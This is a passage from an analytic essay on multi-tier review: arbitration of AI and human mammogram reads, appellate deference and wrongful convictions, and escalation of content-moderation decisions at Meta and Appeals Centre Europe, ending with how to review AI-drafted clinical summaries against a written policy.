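This scepticism led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI system had correctly marked. They dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. They knew the source of the mark in seven of the 13 cases and did not in the other six, so prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation. The AI system's marks may have been less convincing, or the cancers harder to see.

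Despite the better corrections, final accuracy was lower when the AI system read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI system initially raised more false alarms. Unlike in ordinary screening, about four in ten of the women had cancer and the readers had no earlier images, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday practice. The random assignment does make the comparison between AI and human first readers more trustworthy.

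A much larger Swedish trial found similar scepticism in real consensus meetings. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, followed 54,991 women whose mammograms went to two radiologists and an AI system. The meetings recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI system. Yet 22% of the recalled women flagged by only the AI system turned out to have cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist.

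When a meeting is more selective about recalling the women flagged by one source, a higher share of those it recalls will tend to have cancer, so the gap between 22% and 3.4% exaggerates the difference in quality. The total numbers of cancers found don't have this problem. The meetings found 19 cancers among the 1,886 women flagged only by the AI system. They found nine among the 1,858 flagged only by a single radiologist, despite recalling three times as many of these women. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the meetings gave too little weight to the AI system's flags compared with the radiologists'.

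### The cancers that no panel discussed

Even a perfect arbiter would have prevented few of the interval cancers in Norway. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women there for two years after a screening. Two radiologists each score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a case goes to a consensus meeting if either gives a score of 2 or more.

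| What had happened at the screening | Interval cancers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists passed the images, so nobody discussed them | 735 | 80.7% |
| A consensus meeting dismissed the case | 117 | 12.8% |
| The woman was recalled, but tests found no cancer | 59 | 6.5% |

Next-round cancers showed nearly the same pattern, with 81.8% passed by both radiologists and 13.7% dismissed at consensus. The London figures are close, as neither reader in the human arm had flagged 84.6% of the interval cancers. Replacing one reader with the AI system cut that share to 67.6%, but the arbiters then dismissed most of the extra flagged cases. Errors that no reviewer flags also occur in other fields, but few of those fields can measure how common they are.

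Not all of the 117 dismissals were mistakes, either. The odds of an interval cancer were about 2.4 times as high for women dismissed at the meetings as for women whom both radiologists had passed, so the original suspicion was informative. But if the dismissed women had faced only the same risk as the others, about 50 of them would still have had an interval cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues also warn that the later cancer may not be at the spot the radiologists discussed, or even in the same breast.

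Among the cases discussed, the meetings caught about two-thirds of the cancers in women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and spared more than 26,000 other women in this group a recall. In total, 697 women with cancer were recalled, while 340 were not recalled and their cancer was found within about two years.

To catch cancers that never reach arbitration, a programme has to change the first reading. The Swedish MASAI trial did this by using an AI system to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and by showing them the AI's marks as they read. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with this method and 1.76 with standard double reading. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women and established that the AI-supported method was no worse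 on this measure.

Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that women whom a meeting has cleared after a disagreement be screened again after one year instead of two. In their data, that would have meant about 79 extra screenings for every woman whose cancer was later found, with more false alarms and more work for radiologists. But the next reader could compare a new image with the old one, which no senior colleague could have done at the time of the meeting.

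## Deference to the first decision in courts of appeal

The panels that arbitrate mammograms see the same images as the first readers, but appeal judges have less to go on because they work from the written record of a trial they didn't attend. Deference among doctors is mostly a habit that arises when one reader knows another's answer, while appeal judges are also legally required to accept much of what the trial court decided.

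### The record and the rules

In an American trial, a jury or a judge sitting alone decides what happened, and the court applies the law to those facts. If the loser appeals, a panel of judges, usually three, reads the transcript, the exhibits and the lawyers' written arguments. The panel hears no witnesses and, with few exceptions, considers no new evidence.

How closely appeal judges review a decision depends on whether the question is one of fact or of law. *Appealing judgments* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) gives the example of a lawsuit against a cigarette company over second-hand smoke. Whether the plaintiff breathed the smoke, and how much of it, is a question of fact, and appeal judges largely defer to the trial court's answer. Whether the company owes any duty to people who don't smoke is a question of law, which appeal judges decide without giving any weight to the trial judge's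 view. Trial courts likewise spend their time and money on documenting evidence, while appeal courts spend theirs on legal research.

A convicted defendant can also argue that the evidence was too weak. But the judges must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and they can reverse only if no rational juror could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They will therefore usually uphold a conviction that rests on a confident but mistaken eyewitness.

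Under the harmless-error rule, appeal judges leave a verdict in place despite a proven legal error if the error made no difference to the verdict. When the error breached the defendant's constitutional rights, the prosecution must normally show beyond reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The rule avoids pointless retrials, but it requires judges to imagine the trial without the error. As a result, they often form an opinion from the transcript about whether the defendant is guilty, although they have no authority to decide that question.

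### Letting the loser choose the cases

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gives a reason to fund a second court, despite its many limits, instead of spending the money on improving the first. The losing party decides whether to appeal and, having sat through the trial with a lawyer, has some idea whether the court made a mistake. An appeal system can use that knowledge without anyone having to ask for it.

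In the model, the appeal court is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, so an appeal is worth more to the losing party when the decision was wrong (*W*) than when it was right (*R*). If the cost of appealing, *k*, lies between the two (*W* > *k* > *R*), losing parties appeal wrong decisions but not right ones.

Senior A, the hypothetical reviewer who reverses 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, would do well in such a court. If a reversal is worth $100,000 to the loser, an appeal is worth $60,000 on average when the decision was wrong and $10,000 when it was right. If appealing costs $20,000, losers appeal only wrong decisions. If it costs $5,000, they appeal every decision, but the state can limit appeals to wrong decisions by charging a fee of, say, $15,000. If it costs $80,000, nobody appeals, but with a subsidy of $40,000 losers would again appeal only wrong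 decisions.

If only the 200 wrong decisions from the earlier example are appealed, Senior A still fixes 120 of them but no longer overturns 80 right ones. Appeals are also cheap under these conditions, because the higher court hears only a fraction of cases, whereas better trials would cost more in every case. Shavell therefore thinks the loser, not the higher court, should have the right to start an appeal.

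Real appeals are much less selective. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010), Shavell says that Americans file hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and that about three-quarters fail. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the trial court was right, but if appeal courts had Senior A's rates, a success rate of 25% would mean that only about 30% of the appealed decisions were wrong. One reason people appeal correct decisions is that they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's, so they appeal more often than is worthwhile for society. Hylton and Kim (2026), in *The Economics of Appeals*, model what each party stands to lose from the judgment itself and find a bias towards appealing among people convicted of crimes. Someone facing thirty years in prison, for example, has reason to appeal whether or not the trial went wrong.

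Shavell's proposed remedy is to let losing parties ask for a cheap preliminary review first. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The review reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. On those figures, a case with an initial chance below about 23% isn't worth pursuing, one above about 69% should go straight to a full appeal, and the rest should start with the review. (The example counts every reversal as a benefit, which would be a mistake with a reviewer like Senior B, who reverses right and wrong decisions equally often.)

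### Schwartz's objection

Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), argued that the sorting would undermine itself. If losers appeal only wrong decisions, every appealed decision is wrong, and a judge who realises this can reverse every case without reading the file. But once losers learn that judges always reverse, those who deserved to lose will appeal too, and an appeal will no longer be evidence that the decision was wrong.

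Shavell had seen the problem and suggested that procedural rules should forbid judges to draw this inference. Schwartz replied that a judge deciding a case would still have every reason to draw it. In his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996), Shavell defended the assumption that appeal judges rely only on what happened at trial. He had asked teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for her ruling, and that doing so might be grounds for reversal.

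That shows only that judges don't say it, since a rule about what goes into an opinion can't control what a judge infers in private. But most real appeals fail, so a judge who inferred anything from experience would probably expect the next appeal to be weak, which is the opposite of what Schwartz feared.

Daughety and Reinganum modeled appeal judges who learn from a litigant's choice to appeal while trying to predict how a still higher court would read the law. They found that if a shortage of resources makes judges depend more on that signal, it can become less reliable and their decisions worse informed.

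Schwartz's other criticism was that the model lets losers choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach trial as fixed, even though people also choose whether to sue. If better trial courts could attract a better mix of lawsuits, Shavell would be overstating what appeals add. Shavell answered that even if every lawsuit had merit, trial judges could still get the damages or the punishment wrong. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't establish how much of the advantage of appeals would remain.

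### Innocent people on appeal

DNA testing gave researchers a ground truth about guilt, which courts almost never have. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) traced the cases of the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after conviction. The convictions were for rape, murder or both, and all but nine of the defendants had gone to trial. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of the 200, and 16% had falsely confessed.

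Courts had issued written decisions on appeals or later challenges in 133 of the cases. Garrett matched each of the 121 cases that did not involve a death sentence with a randomly chosen appeal from the same state and year, involving the same crimes of conviction but no DNA test.

| | People later cleared by DNA | Matched group |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions reversed, non-capital cases | 11 of 121 (9%) | 12 of 121 (10%) |
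| Convictions reversed, capital cases | 7 of 12 (58%) | None in the group |
| Convictions reversed, all cases | 18 of 133 (14%) | Not applicable |
| A court ruled an error harmless | 32% | 26% |
| A court called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 10% | 8% |

The relevant comparison is 9% against 10%. Findley (2009), in *Innocence Protection in the Appellate Process*, gives a rate of 14% for both groups, but the matched group contains no capital cases to compare with that figure.

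Judged by guilt, the correct-reversal rate for non-capital cases was about 9%. If most people in the matched group were guilty, courts reversed the convictions of guilty people about as often, which makes the appeal courts look like Senior B. But with only 121 cases in each group, the comparison could easily miss a true difference of five or six percentage points in either direction. Also, a court that reverses a guilty person's conviction because the trial was unfair has not made a mistake, since its legal task is to check whether the trial was fair.

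Winning an appeal didn't necessarily help, either. New juries reconvicted 12 of the 18 successful appellants. Another seven people won new trials from one court, but a higher court reversed those correct decisions.

Judges often wrote confidently about the guilt of innocent people. In half of the 133 cases, a court referred to the defendant's likely guilt, and in 13 it called the evidence overwhelming or something close to it. A New York court found such evidence in Jeffrey Deskovic's incriminating statements, which it thought the autopsy supported. In Larry Holdren's case, a federal appeal court ruled that an expert's false testimony about hairs was harmless, although a DNA test had already contradicted that testimony.

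Earl Washington's case shows how this can happen to careful readers. Virginia had sentenced him to death after he confessed to a murder, and a federal appeal court noted that he had supplied accurate details of the crime "without prompting". The judges had correctly read a false record. DNA later showed that Washington was innocent, so he must have got those details from somebody else. In 2006, a federal jury found that a state police investigator had fabricated the confession.

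These defendants also had knowledge that the courts couldn't use. In Shavell's model, losers know something about whether the court made a legal error. An innocent defendant has much better information about guilt, but knowing that the verdict is wrong isn't a ground of appeal. According to Findley, 55% of those convicted on mistaken eyewitness evidence never challenged it. Of the 20 people with written decisions who had confessed falsely, ten brought constitutional claims directly against the confession, and none of those claims succeeded. Sixteen of the 133 asked for a new trial because of newly discovered evidence of innocence, also without success. Most of the 133 probably had no such evidence before they obtained DNA tests.

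### A selected sample

Defenders of appeal courts can fairly object that these are the cases in which appeals had failed. An innocent person who won an appeal and was acquitted at a second trial would not have needed a DNA test, and so would not appear in Garrett's study.

Findley thinks this objection changes little, because the study does include people who won reversals, and because the matched group, which wasn't selected for failed appeals, had a similar reversal rate. Neither point fully answers the objection. The study includes only reversals that were followed by another conviction, or by DNA evidence that emerged before a retrial. The matched group can't show what happens to innocent people in general, because we don't know which of its members were innocent. If six of its 121 members were innocent and courts reversed three of their convictions, the courts would have corrected half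 of the wrongful convictions, but the group's overall reversal rate could still be 10%.

The 9% figure therefore probably underestimates how often appeals rescue innocent people, by an unknown amount. Even so, courts refused to overturn 115 convictions of innocent people in this group. The selection can't explain why some judges were so confident, and the cases show that appeals can miss false evidence that looks sound on paper.

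### The habit of affirming

Formal rules may not account for all of this deference. In *Affirmed*, Davies (1982) studied criminal appeals at a California Court of Appeal, which reversed only about 5% of the convictions it reviewed. The justices he interviewed described working norms that mostly pointed towards affirming, including the harmless-error rule and the substantial-evidence rule. Under the substantial-evidence rule, judges must let a factual finding stand if enough evidence supports it, even if they might have decided differently.

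Davies also thought it mattered that the justices mostly saw serious crimes in which there seemed little doubt about who was guilty. He cites earlier research that quotes California appeal judges on "these rotten little cases". A judge who takes that view will be right about most cases but is likely to be slow to notice an exception, much as arbiters who see mainly false alarms may dismiss a real cancer.

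A low reversal rate could mean that appeal judges defer too much or that trial judges rarely make serious mistakes. Edwards (2019), in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*, tried to separate the two with an experiment. He had law students and political science majors decide appeals, and varied at random which side had won in the lower court. The earlier result significantly influenced who won the appeal. Edwards estimates that this "affirmation bias" may raise the rate at which courts affirm, roughly 90%, by as much as 7%. If he means percentage points, up to seven more appeals in every hundred would succeed without the bias, on top of the ten or so that succeed now.

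However, his participants were students, and 7% is the upper end of the estimate. Judges may trust their own reading of a case more than students do, or years of affirming decisions may have strengthened their habit of deferring. Because the design was random, the lower court's decision also carried no information, which removed the best reason to defer to it. A real trial judge has usually seen the witnesses and is right more often than not, so some deference on the facts may make appeal judges more accurate. Deference is harder to defend on questions of law, which appeal judges are supposed to consider afresh.

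If judges affirm partly because they are short of time, adding judges should lead to more reversals. Howell (2026) tested this in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts. Each added judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.3, so the effect could be zero or substantial. Howell also describes an earlier study by Huang, which found signs that reversals in civil cases fell when a surge of immigration appeals hit two federal courts. Howell could reproduce Huang's estimates with Huang's own data but not with the newer database, so lack of time remains a plausible but unproven part of why judges affirm.

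### The case for appeal courts

Appeal courts are better placed to correct some trial errors, such as a judge misstating the law to the jury, than to correct mistakes about guilt. The transcript records exactly what the judge said. The trial judge may have had a minute to choose those words, while the appeal judges have weeks, law clerks and the arguments of both sides. We expect appeal judges to do better on such questions, mainly because they have more time and resources. It is difficult to prove that they do, because no laboratory test can settle a legal question such as whether a cigarette company owes a duty to a bystander.

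Someone still has to settle such questions, because if trial judges in neighbouring towns disagree about that duty, the same company faces two different laws. Shavell notes that harmonising conflicting decisions can benefit society without benefiting the person who appeals. Top courts concentrate on this work and leave most individual errors alone. Davies reports that in the 1976 fiscal year, California's courts of appeal decided 2,896 criminal appeals with an opinion, while the state's Supreme Court agreed to review 35.

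The law can be uniform and still be wrong. Daughety and Reinganum describe a related model of theirs in which courts of equal rank follow one another's rulings and do less and less research of their own. A mistaken consensus could last indefinitely, because courts must wait for someone to bring a case. Cohen and Dehejia found that whether appeal judges and trial judges matched politically had a growing influence on reversals, especially after 2000 and in the published decisions that set precedents.

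Courts of appeal also have the advantage of using panels. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 78% of the time. Independent second opinions improved the diagnosis of breast biopsies in the same way. But appeal judges on a panel read the same record and discuss it with one another, so if one of them believes a false confession, the others probably will too.

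Escalating a case to more senior judges sometimes doesn't improve the checking. Garrett reports that in 19 of the exonerees' cases, a judge dissented from a ruling against the defendant and remarked on how weak the prosecution's case was. In Lesly Jean's case, a dissenting judge thought the question of his guilt was close, but the majority had the authority to decide, and the North Carolina Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1984.

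The prospect of an appeal may also make trial judges more careful, as Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*. Counting reversals would not measure that benefit.

### Reviewing without the evidence

Jean eventually won in a federal appeal court in 1991, on the claim that the authorities had concealed their use of hypnosis on the victim to obtain an identification. Like the judges in 1984, these judges had higher authority than the trial court, but they also had a fact that the defence had lacked at trial.

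The medical director in the clinic was in much the same position as the 1984 judges, because she had only the two doctors' notes. She could tell whether the senior physician's reasoning had a gap or whether someone had ignored the clinic's rules. But if both doctors had described the mole's colour wrongly, neither she nor a more distinguished director could have found out by reading the notes more carefully.

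The same limit applies when a senior reviewer of AI outputs receives only a summary and the first-line reviewer's comments. If the AI system wrote the summary, its mistakes look like established facts to reviewers at every tier. To correct them, the senior reviewer needs the original material, such as the full conversation or the photograph, and the power to order a new test. Appeal courts have a version of this power, since they can send a case back for a hearing on the evidence, which was as far as nine of the exonerees got.

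New tests are also possible only if someone kept the evidence. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled against Larry Youngblood, who had complained that the police failed to preserve biological samples properly. Twelve years later, laboratories could test the degraded samples, and the results cleared him.

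## Content moderation, where the higher tier helps define what is correct

Whether a Facebook post is hate speech depends on the platform's rules, which the platform wrote and can change. A laboratory can't test this, though it could eventually test Youngblood's samples. A senior reviewer who reverses a moderator's decision may have noticed a mistake or may have settled what an unclear rule will mean from now on, and a count of reversals doesn't distinguish between the two.

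### From the filter to the outside appeal

*Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, reviews posts. An automated filter checks them first and finds most of the rule-breaking content that Meta removes, before any user reports it. Human moderators judge cases that the filter can't settle. Cases can then move up to regional teams, an escalations team and, rarely, the company's leadership. A user who still objects can appeal to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts whom Meta pays through an irrevocable trust. Users in the European Union can also turn to independent dispute bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe.

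The lower tiers handle far more posts than the higher ones. The Oversight Board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* reported that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even 99% accuracy would have left a million mistakes a day.

They also know less about each post. In 2021 the filter was wrongly removing breast cancer awareness posts, partly because it handled text laid over images badly. A person can read the text but may not know why someone posted it. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, reports that in late 2023 Meta began letting users explain themselves when they appeal. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules, and 80% of the people appealing added an explanation.

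Higher tiers also have more discretion. Only specialised teams can apply certain exceptions, such as the "newsworthiness" allowance, which lets a rule-breaking post stay up when seeing it is in the public interest. A higher tier may therefore reverse a moderator's decision to remove such a post, even if she followed her instructions exactly.

The Oversight Board has the most time and the widest discretion. It assigns each full case to a panel of five members, invites public comments for two weeks and allows itself up to 90 days. It can question Meta, though Meta fully answered only 58 of the Board's 74 questions in a 2022 inquiry. It judges posts against Meta's stated values and human rights commitments as well as Meta's rules. So when the Board reverses a moderator, we can't tell from the reversal alone whether the cause was better judgment, more information, more time or a different standard.

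### What Meta does when the Board picks a case

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals (*2024 Annual Report*, 2025). According to its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), members should look for cases from a range of countries and languages that could set a precedent, matter to public debate and affect many people. The criteria also list priorities, including elections, armed conflict and automated enforcement.

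A committee of Oversight Board members draws up a shortlist of posts. Meta then reviews those posts again and often changes its mind before the Board has ruled on them. The Board reported that Meta found its original decision wrong in 51 of the 130 cases shortlisted up to the end of 2021 (39%), and in 14 of 20 in the first quarter of 2022 (70%). For 2022 as a whole, Gizmodo (2023) reported 32 of 50 (64%).

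The next two annual reports don't give this rate, but they include counts of "summary decisions", which the Board issues in some cases where Meta has already reversed itself. These made up 31 of the 65 decisions in 2024. According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), they made up 29 of 53 in 2023, and the Board overturned Meta's original decision about 90% of the time. That 90% includes many cases that Meta was no longer contesting. Without the summary decisions, it would be roughly 19 of 24, or four in five.

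These figures don't measure how often Meta is wrong in general, because the Board doesn't choose its cases at random and says it seeks out challenging and borderline ones. On a truly borderline post, a second reviewer might reach a different answer nearly half the time, even with no better judgment than the first.

But some of the posts were clear-cut. One of the Oversight Board's first summary decisions, published in 2023, concerned a poem praising Amílcar Cabral, who led the struggle against colonial rule in Guinea-Bissau. Meta had removed it under its rules on dangerous people and organisations, although Cabral was not on its list of them. The company thought its reviewers might have confused him with someone who was. In another case, Meta had left up a post that compared an identifiable woman to a truck, although its rules forbid such attacks on private individuals and users had reported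 the post more than 500 times.

Simply having someone review these posts could have corrected the mistakes. The clearest example is a nude AI-generated image of an Indian public figure. Neowin reports that Meta's system automatically closed a user's complaint because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image once the Board had picked the case. An ordinary moderator who reviewed the complaint might well have removed it too.

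More attention from the same tier doesn't always help, though. Three moderators reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, and it stayed up even though the Board later found that it broke four rules. The second review after shortlisting may also come from more specialised staff with more context than the first reviewer had. Meta also has a reason to concede, because the Board may otherwise publish a full decision against it. The figures show that Meta can often reach a different answer without an order from above, but they can't show how much of the change comes from attention alone.

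### Appeals that nobody could review

Appeals Centre Europe handles many more cases than the Board. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can submit a dispute to it for free, and it decides whether the platform followed its own policies. Its second *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that year, the Centre's staff reviewed 1,433 cases in which someone had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. They disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them, or 70%.

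The rate varied from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. It was much lower for some other kinds of content. For example, staff overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as misinformation.

In most disputes, however, the Centre's staff never saw the content. If a platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can decide in the user's favour by default. (For posts that are still online, it can sometimes use the user's link instead.)

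| What the user challenged | Decisions after review | Share overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | About 2,160 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| A post the platform removed | About 590 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| An account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

A default decision records only that the platform sent no content to evaluate, so the 88% reversal rate that includes defaults doesn't show how often platforms were wrong. Users won nearly all suspension disputes when defaults are counted, but only about a third of those in which somebody could examine the content. Even that rate may not be typical, because Meta sent the content for fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

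The 70% is also not the platforms' error rate for hate speech. Three civil society groups that campaign against hate speech or monitor it submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes the Centre reviewed. Such groups know the rules and look for violations, so we would expect them to find many posts that platforms should have removed. The Centre agreed with them 68% of the time.

Even when the Centre has reviewed a post, its decision doesn't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. The Centre still doesn't receive consistent data on what platforms do next, so it can't calculate an overall compliance rate. Of the more than 1,000 decisions in the three groups' disputes, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Platforms rejected the rest or didn't reply. Some other users did better. For example, Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture, and TikTok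 told the Centre that it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user.

The Centre may therefore have judged many of these posts better than the platforms did without getting them removed. The Oversight Board has the authority the Centre lacks. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts and, according to the Board, has done so. But the Board rules on a few dozen cases a year. A critic quoted by Dawn (2025) said that effective oversight of so many users "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster".

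### Extra review for prominent accounts

In 2013 Meta also began using extra tiers of review for people it considered important, in a system now called cross-check. Normally, Meta removes a post soon after a filter or a moderator finds that it breaks the rules. If the author was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up while more people reviewed it. By October 2021 the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, including politicians, journalists, human rights defenders, celebrities and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add names to the lists.

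The Board first heard of cross-check in 2021, while it was reviewing the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. After the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents about the system, Meta asked the Board for an opinion.

Meta's main argument was that some mistakes do more damage than others. If it wrongly removes a post by a journalist in a war zone, or by a page with ten million followers, many people lose something they wanted or needed to see. This is a reasonable basis for spending more time on some posts, even if the extra reviewers are no better than the first ones on ordinary cases.

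But a large audience also makes it more harmful to leave a bad post up. The Oversight Board found that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and the posts stayed visible during that time, when they were likely to spread fastest. The Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* describes one case in which a famous footballer posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video was viewed 56 million times before it was removed by Meta, which blamed the delay on a review backlog.

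Cross-check could also correct only one kind of mistake, the flagging of an acceptable post. As with arbitration in breast screening, the higher tier saw only cases that someone had already flagged, so it never saw the bad posts that the first tier had missed. It could also wrongly clear a bad post that had been flagged. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err towards leaving listed users' posts up, because of the "perception of censorship".

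Listed users' posts could also reach staff with the power to apply every exception in Meta's rules. If a famous person and an unknown person published the same words, only the famous one would have a realistic chance of a newsworthiness exception. Some of the difference in outcomes may therefore have come from the reviewers' discretion rather than greater accuracy.

We can't tell whether the extra reviews made decisions more accurate, because Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked this. The Board concluded that the system seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. It made 32 recommendations, including that Meta publish figures on how well cross-check works, give priority to users whose speech matters for human rights, and hide the most serious violations while reviewers consider them.

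Meta has since cleared the backlog and now resolves most cases in 96% less time. It has also shortened by 55% a separate list that exempted some users from enforcement of particular rules. These changes reduce the harm from delay, but faster decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

Meta also describes a system that relies less on seniority. It sends some decisions back for further review until a majority of reviewers agree, and requires more reviews for posts that are spreading widely or could do serious harm. This system resembles the simulated second opinions on breast biopsies, although Meta doesn't say whether its reviewers judge independently.

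### When a ruling makes the rule

All these comparisons assume that each post has a right answer under the rules, and that a higher tier is more or less likely to find it. Sometimes the rule is too vague to give one. Suppose a policy forbids threats, and protesters write a slogan that literally wishes death on a ruler but use it to mean "down with him". Two careful moderators could read the policy and reach opposite answers. If a senior body then allows the slogan, it has chosen one of the readings the policy permitted rather than discovered that one of the moderators was wrong.

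The Board faced this question during Iran's protests in 2022, over the phrase "marg bar Khamenei". It decided that Meta should treat the phrase as political rhetoric rather than a threat to Iran's Supreme Leader. Meta agreed to do so while the protests continued, and Instagram posts with the phrase rose by almost 30%. A moderator who removed the slogan before the ruling was enforcing the rule as Meta then understood it, but the same removal a month later would have been a mistake.

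A higher tier can also reject a clear rule, as the Board did with Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it assumed the word was always praise. The word led to more removals than any other. The Board pointed out that it has many uses and asked Meta to change the rule, which Meta largely did. Most of the earlier removals were probably correct applications of a bad rule, so counting them as moderators' errors would blame the first tier for a decision that people above it had made.

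A reversal can also occur because the tiers apply different standards, as with the disability judges and the office that reviewed their decisions. In a case from Mexico, the Board used the newsworthiness allowance, which ordinary moderators may not apply, to restore a post showing the assassination of a mayoral candidate. In 2023 it restored two pictures of a bare-chested transgender and non-binary couple. It did so partly because it found that Meta's nudity policy discriminated against women, trans and non-binary people, a reason that no moderator could have used to leave a post up.

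The company can also change the standard. Meta overhauled its content policies in January 2025, and The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board criticised it for announcing the changes "hastily". In its first rulings on individual posts after the overhaul, the Board upheld some of Meta's decisions to leave controversial posts up and ordered it to remove others containing racist slurs. The Board's ruling on a post is final, but Meta still writes most of the policy that the next panel will apply.

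Meta also decides whether to follow the Board's recommendations. The Board's five-year review says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The 2024 annual report gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but that counts recommendations still in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Published information showed that Meta had fully or partly implemented only 107, about a third.

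If the higher tier is writing the rule, asking how accurate it is makes little sense. We can still ask whether people can understand its rules, whether moderators can apply them consistently, and whether they prevent harm without silencing too much legitimate speech. A group with members from many countries may write better rules than a lone moderator, and spending 90 days on a decision is easier to justify when it will govern thousands of later posts. But someone may be good at writing rules without being good at spotting errors, or the reverse.

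### Mistakes on any reading

Some moderation decisions still have a clear right answer, even when the rule is vague. Whether Cabral was on Meta's list, for example, is a question of fact. Satire can be just as clear. Meta once removed a post saying that "we" would hang Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, even though the post explained that this was a metaphor for suspending him from office. The moderator or filter apparently missed the explanation. Mistranslation causes similar mistakes, because the reviewer is judging words the author never wrote.

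Platforms make mistakes like these both when they remove content and when they leave it up. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit organisation reported hundreds of racist Instagram comments to Appeals Centre Europe, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. Meta's policy forbids such dehumanising comparisons. The Centre disagreed with Meta's decision to leave the comments up in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report. It is hard to read the policy in a way that would allow those comments.

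For plain mistakes, accuracy has its ordinary meaning, and a higher tier can be better or worse at finding them. A reviewer's knowledge of the language may matter more than their rank. One of the three civil society groups, digiQ, reported hate speech, mostly in Slovak, that platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. The Centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the group's cases that it reviewed. A native speaker on the first tier could probably have caught much of this hate speech without escalation.

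The published rates mix plain mistakes with disagreements about interpretation. The Centre's 70% must include both, but the count doesn't show how much of each. Even Meta's reversals of its own decisions don't separate them, since a company might concede a debatable case to avoid an argument.

A platform could get a rough idea of whether reversals correct mistakes or settle unclear policy by giving a sample of reversed decisions to several moderators who know the language. Each would judge independently, with the full context and the policy as it stood at the time, but without knowing what the senior reviewer decided. If nearly all of them agreed with the senior reviewer, the original decision was probably a mistake. If they split evenly, the policy probably didn't settle the question, and the platform should rewrite it before blaming anyone.

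### AI outputs judged against a written policy

Organisations also often check AI outputs against a written policy, and the same confusion can arise. Suppose the clinic's policy requires AI-drafted summaries to mention "anything clinically significant", and a draft leaves out the patient's remark that her mole had changed colour. The junior doctor marks this as a violation, the senior physician disagrees, and this time the medical director agrees with the junior doctor.

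If the doctors disagree about whether the patient made the remark, a recording of the visit can settle it. The director can settle whether a reported change of colour counts as "clinically significant" under the policy by deciding that it always does, but she can't settle whether the mole is a melanoma by making a ruling. Her ruling on the policy is useful even if the opposite one would have been just as defensible, because thirty doctors can now apply the same rule.

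A clinic that records only "reversed by director" will lose these distinctions. It could instead ask the director to note whether she was correcting a fact, choosing between readings of the policy, making an exception or changing the policy. The correct-reversal and false-reversal rates make sense for corrections of fact and for breaches that are clear on any reading. Where she has chosen a reading or changed the policy, the first-line reviewers made no error for her to correct, so the clinic should judge them only on cases they review after learning of the ruling.

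If the clinic tests a new version of the AI system against old summaries, it also needs to know which version of the policy each verdict followed. Otherwise the system may lose marks for following the current rule, or gain marks for repeating an interpretation that the director has since rejected.

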